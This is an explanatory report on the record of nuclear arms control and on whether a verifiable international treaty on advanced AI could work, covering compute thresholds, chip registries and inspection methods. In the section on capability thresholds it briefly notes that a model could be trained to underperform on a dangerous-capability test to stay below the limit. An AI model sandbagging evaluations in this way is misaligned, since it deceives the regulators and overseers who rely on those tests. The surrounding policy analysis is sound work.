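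Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had stopped its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. The agency that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whose palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspections thorough enough to prove that the programmes had ended would therefore have revealed how to reach him. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance to inspections as a sign that he still had weapons.

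Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict the 2003 war would have been avoided. That is uncertain, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and some officials wanted it regardless of the weapons. Their theory is more convincing about which agreements states reach than about why particular wars begin. They also note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but the figure doesn't show how much of that spending better inspection methods could have prevented.

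Domestic politics may also matter. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political upheaval in a country can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty about what its government will do.

Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be easier when a trusted third party inspects, sensors improve, or both societies are open. A third party must keep each side's military secrets from the other while reporting any violation, and Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt that it will do both. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then have to look almost everywhere, and each visit may expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

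## What did nuclear agreements achieve?

States have negotiated over nuclear weapons since 1946, long enough to compare the effects of treaties with those of national laws, alliances and military power.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting the technology under international control. The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Peaceful and military programmes both need enriched uranium or plutonium, so the committee doubted that inspectors could reliably tell them apart. It recommended an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so nobody would have to prove what it was for.

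Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented the plan to the UN in June 1946. He added that violators should be punished without fail and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the control system was working. The Soviet Union, which insisted on keeping its veto, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up controls later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

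The main obstacle to agreement was who would go first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. A better sequence might not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered a rapid weapons programme, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

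The United States relied on secrecy. An August 1946 law barred officials from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The secrecy may have slowed other countries, but Britain still tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

### The IAEA

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest bargain, in which countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted checks on how they used it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states founded in 1957, provides this help and carries out the checks, known as safeguards. It can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish one.

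Early safeguards covered only the reactors or materials that a supplier had provided on condition that they be inspected. A country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another one nearby that they never saw. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that receiving peaceful nuclear assistance made countries more likely to start weapons programmes, because it gave them skills and materials they could also use for weapons.

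### The bargain of 1968

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China's nuclear test the following year surprised both superpowers and led them to cooperate, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

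The NPT divides its members into two classes. The five countries that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

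The treaty's disarmament clause is vague because it was a compromise, according to *The NPT at 50* (Kutchesfahani, 2018). India and Sweden wanted to link the treaty to specific steps, such as a freeze on weapons production. The superpowers refused, so Mexico proposed the "good faith" wording. The clause sets no deadline and assigns no one to check whether the five countries comply. Argentina's ambassador called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". The treaty also doesn't guarantee that anyone will protect a member from nuclear attack, although countries without nuclear weapons asked for this throughout the talks.

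Despite these terms, nearly every country eventually joined. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the number of parties at 191. One reason is that many governments wanted a bomb mainly if their neighbours had one, so a treaty that also bound their neighbours was useful to them. Switzerland, which had considered building nuclear weapons, signed in 1969 but said it would wait for others to ratify. It ratified in 1977, after 99 other states had.

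A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if it explains to the Security Council which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The notice period gives the Council time to respond. But the treaty sets no penalty for a state that leaves and then builds a bomb with what it learned as a member.

### Declared and undeclared material

NPT safeguards work like a financial audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for a weapon goes missing. The IAEA sets that amount at 25 kilograms for weapons-grade uranium.

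An audit of declared material can miss an undeclared plant. Iraq was a member of the NPT and had passed its inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with wider powers from the Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA had been inspecting about twice a year. Iraq had also planned to take highly enriched fuel from its declared reactors and turn it into a bomb between inspections. CSIS cites experts who concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

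The IAEA's board responded by confirming that inspectors should check whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state with a protocol must also report activities such as mining uranium and making centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which may reveal traces of enriched uranium long after work at a site has stopped. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force.

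Inspections still have serious gaps. Syria had no Additional Protocol, and the IAEA largely missed a reactor that Israel bombed there in 2007. Libya ended its secret programme in 2003 mainly because of American and British intelligence and secret talks. Inspectors have a better record of confirming that a programme has ended, as they did in Libya and in Iraq in the 1990s. They also checked South Africa's past production after it dismantled six bombs and joined the NPT in 1991.

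Kutchesfahani regards South Africa as evidence that the Non-Proliferation Treaty created a norm against nuclear weapons, because President F. W. de Klerk believed the country had to join to regain international respect. But South Africa was also ending apartheid to escape sanctions, and the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola had removed its main military threat. De Klerk therefore had other reasons to disarm, and the treaty probably gave him a convincing way to prove that he had done so.

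### Three outsiders and the supplier countries

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they broke none of its rules by building nuclear weapons. Israel almost certainly had them by the end of the 1960s, although it has never confirmed this. It used a reactor that France had helped to build. In 1974, India tested a device with plutonium from a Canadian reactor that it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Pakistan responded with its own programme, and both countries carried out several tests in May 1998.

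India's test showed supplier countries that a buyer's promise was not enough. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines are soft law, which each member applies through its own export controls. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group extended the guidelines to goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Members also agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material.

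These controls made weapons programmes slower and more expensive, and left India short of uranium for its power stations. But they did not stop people from taking knowledge abroad, or factories in countries outside the suppliers' group from making parts. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch company, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and his network had centrifuge parts for Libya made at a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the group.

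The other weakness was that suppliers made exceptions for friendly countries. In 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme, but restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Pakistan became an important ally. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main condition at the urging of the United States. India agreed in return to put more of its civilian reactors under safeguards, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT.

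### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it declared. The IAEA asked to see two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice during talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The two countries agreed in 1994 that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

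That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In January 2003 North Korea revived its old withdrawal notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The Security Council could have treated the withdrawal as a threat to peace, but Kutchesfahani doubts that anything short of further sanctions, and perhaps even war, would have stopped the programme.

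Inspection therefore largely worked in North Korea, but enforcement failed. CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under NPT safeguards. This makes the treaty look slightly more successful than it was, because North Korea probably extracted some of its plutonium while it was a member.

### What the statistics show

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. But his warning is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the NPT, because he was arguing for action and many of the countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. Critics argue that the treaty doesn't restrain its members, because the countries that join are those without nuclear ambitions. Defenders reply that inspections make cheating riskier and that membership creates domestic supporters of compliance, such as power companies that depend on imported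 fuel.

Researchers have used statistics to test whether the NPT reduced proliferation. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu surveyed 13 earlier studies. Six linked the NPT with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Fuhrmann and Lupu also tried to correct for the selection effect.

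Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate observation and used measurable facts to estimate how likely the country was to have ratified the NPT. They then matched observations that looked very similar, except that one country was a member and the other was not. If the two countries really had the same interest in nuclear weapons, any difference in their behaviour should come from the treaty.

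Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

Matching can only correct for what researchers can measure, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it. Suppose 100 countries look identical in the data, but 20 secretly want nuclear weapons. Each of the 20 has a 10% chance of pursuing them in any year, whether or not it joins the treaty, and the other 80 never do. If 75 of the 80 join but only 5 of the 20, an average of about 0.6% of members and 7.5% of non-members will pursue weapons each year. The treaty would look highly effective even though it changed no country's behaviour.

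Hidden intentions could also make the treaty look weaker than it is. A government may join as cover for a weapons programme, or a new leader with nuclear ambitions may inherit a predecessor's commitment. Studies also have few cases to work with. Only ten countries are known or generally thought to have built nuclear weapons, and historians often disagree about when a secret programme began or ended, so reclassifying a few events can change a study's result.

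Fuhrmann and Lupu tested whether a hidden factor could reverse their finding and concluded that its effect would have to be quite large. CSIS considers their work the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that data alone can ever settle the question. The direction of their estimate is more reliable than its size.

### Alliances and sanctions

Alliances are an important rival explanation for why some states did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the money and skill to build them, but the United States had promised to defend both countries and could threaten to withdraw that protection. South Korea had a secret weapons programme when it ratified the NPT in 1975, under pressure from the United States and Canada. The following year, further American pressure led it to cancel the purchase of a French plutonium plant. South Korea's dependence on American troops may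 do more than its NPT membership to explain why it did not build nuclear weapons.

In a 2015 article, Coe and Vaynman argued that the NPT rested on collusion between the superpowers, each of which restrained its own allies. This fits the early decades well, but CSIS objects that the treaty outlived the Cold War. China and France joined in 1992, Argentina and Brazil followed later in the decade, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

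Sanctions are another explanation for why more countries have not built nuclear weapons. They have often failed against countries that already had weapons programmes, such as Pakistan and North Korea. But Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that sanctions work mainly by deterring countries from starting a programme, an effect those cases don't show. Since the late 1970s, American law has required aid cuts for certain nuclear activities, which made the threat more credible to countries that depended on the United States.

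The effects of sanctions and alliances are hard to separate from those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because they work through it. A country that imposes sanctions needs evidence of a violation, which inspectors may supply, and a rule that other governments accept. An alliance can persuade a country to give up a weapons programme, and safeguards then help to reassure its neighbours. The NPT would probably have achieved little without powerful states willing to act on what inspectors found, but those states would have had less information and a weaker case for action without the NPT.

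### What American and Russian limits cut

The NPT had much less effect on the countries that already had nuclear weapons. Kutchesfahani puts the peak world stockpile at about 64,000 weapons and reports that it began to fall only in 1988, eighteen years after the treaty entered into force. She credits the NPT with part of the 85% reduction by 2018. The timing suggests that the treaty's part was small, because the cuts coincided with the end of the Cold War and with direct agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia.

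| Agreement | In force | Main limit on each side |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | No new launchers for long-range land-based missiles, and a ceiling on submarine launchers |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads |
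| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 long-range missiles and bombers |

SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. START I brought real cuts. New START's limit of 1,550 long-range warheads was roughly 85% lower than the 10,000 or so each side had in 1990. The actual reduction was somewhat smaller, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead even if it could carry many more. None of these treaties required either side to destroy the warheads it removed from missiles, and both kept thousands in storage.

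Some of the largest cuts did not require a treaty. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. That year Congress also began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, including those that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had inherited. All three gave up the weapons and joined the NPT. Ukraine received assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014, which may make other countries less willing to accept such assurances.

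The treaties made each side's nuclear forces more predictable to the other. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year and received regular data on the other's forces, so neither had to plan for the worst. This system broke down before the treaty ended. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

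New START expired in February 2026. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) points out that the United States and Russia now have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. Russia proposed that both countries keep to the old limits for another year, but the United States had not accepted by June. The United States wants future talks to include China, which is expanding its own arsenal.

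### The attacks on Iran

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant, and IAEA reports described the programme in detail from 2003. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran then began to exceed the limits, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The NPT sets no maximum level of enrichment, so a member can come close to making a bomb with material it has declared.

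On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the attacks nine days later. The bombs destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, but seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

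The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the bombing had not affected. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June on ending the war, but the 60 days they had set for a final agreement ran out in August.

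Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025 or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but outsiders now know much less about what it still has.

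Iran remains a party to the NPT. On 23 November 2026 its foreign ministry said it had made no decision to leave, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Parliament was considering withdrawal, and Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had said that Iran might leave if the attacks resumed. Earlier that month, the clerics who appoint the supreme leader called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity". According to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026), the council would decide and the supreme leader would have the final say.

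Other governments may conclude that a nuclear weapon would protect them better than membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran stayed in the treaty without building a bomb, and two countries with nuclear weapons attacked it. North Korea left, built one and has not suffered a comparable attack. However, Iran's secrecy and its stock of highly enriched uranium were a large part of why its opponents attacked, and most treaty members have neither.

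### The 2026 review conference

Every five years, NPT members review how the treaty is working and try to adopt a document by consensus. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The president of the conference, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

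The draft was already weak. It shrank from 13 pages to eight, partly because the five recognised nuclear powers removed wording that would have committed them to disarmament talks. But other members stopped the United States from deleting support for the nuclear-test-ban treaty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that members might have failed to agree even without the dispute over Iran, since they also disagreed about North Korea and the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russia occupies.

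A treaty can still work even if a conference of its members fails. Any one of 191 members can block consensus, so the outcome may depend on the least cooperative government. The dispute may also have little to do with how most members behave. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the occupied power plant. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the latest failure that members' legal duties don't depend on a final document.

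The results of past conferences have also been a poor guide to the spread of nuclear weapons. Members reached consensus in 1985, when nuclear arsenals were close to their peak and Iraq was hiding its programme. They failed to agree in 1990, but within two years South Africa, China and France had joined the treaty. In 2000 members agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament, but the nuclear powers never completed most of them, and North Korea left the treaty less than three years later.

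Repeated failure still matters if it makes members less willing to keep their side of the bargain. Nakamitsu warned the five nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would honour their obligations while the five neglected disarmament. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". So far, however, members have expressed their frustration mainly in speeches, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

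## Could a binding treaty on advanced AI work?

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI model a company or government may build. By early December 2026, governments had signed one binding convention on AI, which had not taken effect, and had issued several non-binding texts. The United States and China had begun to talk about AI.

| Instrument | Who has committed | To what | With what check |
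|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, of which one has ratified | Keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each party's own reports and oversight body, once in force |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Shared evidence and discussion | None |
| UN call for a risk framework | Nobody | Agreeing on a framework within a year | None yet |
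| Paris Call | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | Shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents, outside testing "where appropriate" | No deadlines or common risk limits |
| US–China talks | Two governments, mostly through spoken statements | A dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and unspecified "guardrails" | None |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but by late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention enters into force at least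 three months after a fifth signatory ratifies it, so it cannot take effect before February 2027. At least three of the five must be member states of the Council, which the EU is not.

The treaty text from the Council of Europe (2024) requires states to apply its rules to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a state must either apply the convention's principles directly, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. The EU declared that it would meet this duty through its AI Act, so ratification gave companies in Europe few, if any, new duties.

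The exemptions matter more for dangerous technology. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention might apply if an agent broke into a health database during a test, but it would not apply to a model in a military laboratory.

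Each party to the convention must report on its measures within two years and appoint an independent body at home to oversee compliance. The parties settle disputes by negotiation, and any of them can leave with a little over three months' notice. The convention gives no one the right to inspect another country's developers. China took no part in the drafting, so it could join only by invitation after the convention takes effect, and every existing party would have to agree.

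### The UN, Paris and the US–China talks

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but cannot force developers to provide it. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The Dialogue's main strength is its breadth. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI. But the United States, home to many of the leading developers, had voted against appointing the panel's members.

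At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

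A framework need not be a treaty. Guterres explicitly asked for a legally binding instrument only on autonomous weapons. But his argument tends to support a binding agreement on AI more broadly. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he had warned in September that voluntary pauses would not work if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline.

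French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call on 9 November. Its text, also published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signers. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the Call lacks enforcement power. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to access markets. This condition would give the Call some force, but governments would first have to write it into national law.

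The US–China talks involve the fewest countries and could matter most. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

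### Three designs for a treaty

A framework convention establishes general duties and a permanent forum, and leaves strict limits to later agreements, called protocols, which states join separately. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas examined this design for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. To protect the ozone layer, governments adopted a convention without any limits on chemicals in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol only two years later. The process was much slower for the climate. A 1992 convention led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect only in 2005 and never included the United States.

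The Council of Europe convention is itself a framework, and its preamble allows for further instruments. But it would be a poor base for limits on the most powerful models, because it does not cover defence and China could not easily join. A new convention could begin with incident reports and shared testing methods. The risk is that governments would sign the general part and never agree on a protocol.

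A conditional treaty imposes its main duties only once a developer or model crosses a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Any developer above it would have to have its models, information security and management audited, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order it to pause. States may find it easier to accept duties that do not apply yet. But the leading developer's home state will have the most to lose by admitting that the threshold has been crossed.

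The threshold could also be a capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. This measures danger more directly than computation does. But inspectors can test a capability only once the model exists, whereas a developer knows before training how much computation it plans to use. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test to stay below the threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies agree on capability limits, measured by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that this measure would be easy to game.

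The third design is a club that gives its members benefits it withholds from outsiders. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other members, and keep advanced chips from states that would undercut the rules. Withholding chips is a form of trade penalty, and it does not require every state to agree first. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants a weaker version for small states, in which a buyer could insist on the power to cut off a model in an emergency.

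A chip club has most influence over countries that cannot make their own chips, and China is investing heavily so that it can make its own. The supplier must also be willing to refuse sales for safety reasons. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, which suggests that he valued control of the chips more for income and bargaining power than for safety.

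### How to check a limit on training runs

Any of these designs might include a rule requiring a treaty body's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts of power. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to account for the chips, visit the data centres, find out what the chips were doing, and look for undeclared sites.

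Under such a treaty, each state would declare its AI chips, and a registry would track every chip from the factory to its destruction. Ansari, who rated 20 hardware-based methods for readiness, considers a registry feasible in the near term. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so new chips would be fairly easy to record. Chips already sold, some of them smuggled, would be harder to find.

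Software could help confirm where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. A network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, by one estimate.

Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the registry. This needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour, and inspectors cannot see what happens between visits. Inspections could also expose trade secrets or military work, the same conflict between verification and secrecy that has made arms control rare.

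**Checking workloads.** An accurate count of chips does not show what they are being used for. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Software using such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were undeclared training runs, the software would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag 49 other jobs.

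A more reliable method would have chips save records of training as it happens. Inspectors could then rerun short segments of the training to check whether the records were genuine. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a state had a million registered chips and used 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. Researchers have described such protocols, but nobody has yet built one that is both secure and efficient enough.

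The chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, and chips containing it would take another four years to become common enough. If work started at the beginning of 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and 2035.

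**Finding undeclared sites.** Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre, and electricity and customs records can reveal unusual power use or chip imports. These signs cannot distinguish AI training from weather simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would give false alarms. Small sites are easy to miss. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, drew only about 150 kilowatts on average. A state could divide a training run among several small sites. Start-ups have already used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents.

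| Step | Available now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips | Analysis of trade data | Full registry and location checks (near term) |
| Inspect data centres | Periodic visits | Inspections that can defeat active deception |
| Check workloads | Cloud records; software that recognises training by cooperative users | Secure training records; tamper-resistant meters |
| Find undeclared sites | Satellites, power and customs data | Reliable ways to tell AI training from other computing |

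Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Many of these methods are practical because the world depends on a few chip factories, and that dependence may end before the methods are ready.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, is somewhat more hopeful. It describes six largely independent approaches, including whistleblower programmes and monitoring devices attached to existing chips, so a treaty would not have to rely on a perfect chip. Three independent checks that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. Some of the devices do not exist yet either, but attaching them to existing chips should be quicker than waiting for a new generation of chips.

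Once a violation is detected, the treaty's members must decide how to respond. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working, or slow to 1% of their normal speed, unless an authority renews their licence. Few governments would let a rival hold that power. A system that required several governments to approve each large computing run would be fairer, but no prototype exists.

### Does counting operations measure danger?

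Kaplan's statement of 4 December also casts doubt on the threshold. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had usually been too high. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ would have let Anthropic train most of that year's models without seeking approval.

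*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. To keep restricting the same capability, the treaty would have to cut its limit tenfold about every 15 months.

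Each cut to the compute threshold makes the rule harder to check. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 2,900 H100s for 100 days and about 4 megawatts. In the sampling example, inspectors who checked 100 chips would have about a 25% chance of detecting such a run, and they would have to check about 1,000 to bring that chance back to 95%.

Political pressure may instead push the limit up. The computation used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more developers each year, and some researchers have already recommended raising the EU's from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. Ansari also notes that developers can get around a threshold by improving an existing model with a small amount of extra training, using a large model to teach a smaller one, or letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question.

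These problems are serious for a fixed cap on single training runs, but less so for oversight of computing in general. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need chips to experiment and run their models as well as to do the final training run. A treaty could therefore monitor all the computing power each large developer controls, and use the size of a run only to decide which models to examine first.

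The treaty would also need a quick way to change its numbers. An amendment to the Council of Europe convention takes effect only after every party accepts it. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds all parties.

### What the nuclear comparison can teach

Proposals for an AI treaty often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The peace researcher Sophia Hatz has reviewed 43 works on the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that the comparison fails on the point that matters most. Koonin, a physicist and former US Department of Energy official, points out that a nuclear programme needs rare materials and large, distinctive plants. A trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy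 in seconds and run without any sign visible from outside.

An enrichment plant can supply a power station or a nuclear bomb, but the bomb itself has almost no peaceful use, whereas the same AI model can help both a doctor and a hacker. Governments ran most nuclear weapons programmes, while private companies build most frontier models and guard their designs from one another as well as from foreign states. AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which shows other countries that a state has developed a nuclear weapon.

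The comparison works better between chips and enrichment equipment, since both are hard to make, come from few suppliers and have to be housed somewhere while in use. But the comparison only helps before a model exists. Inspectors can confirm that a country has dismantled its bombs, as they did in South Africa, but they could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

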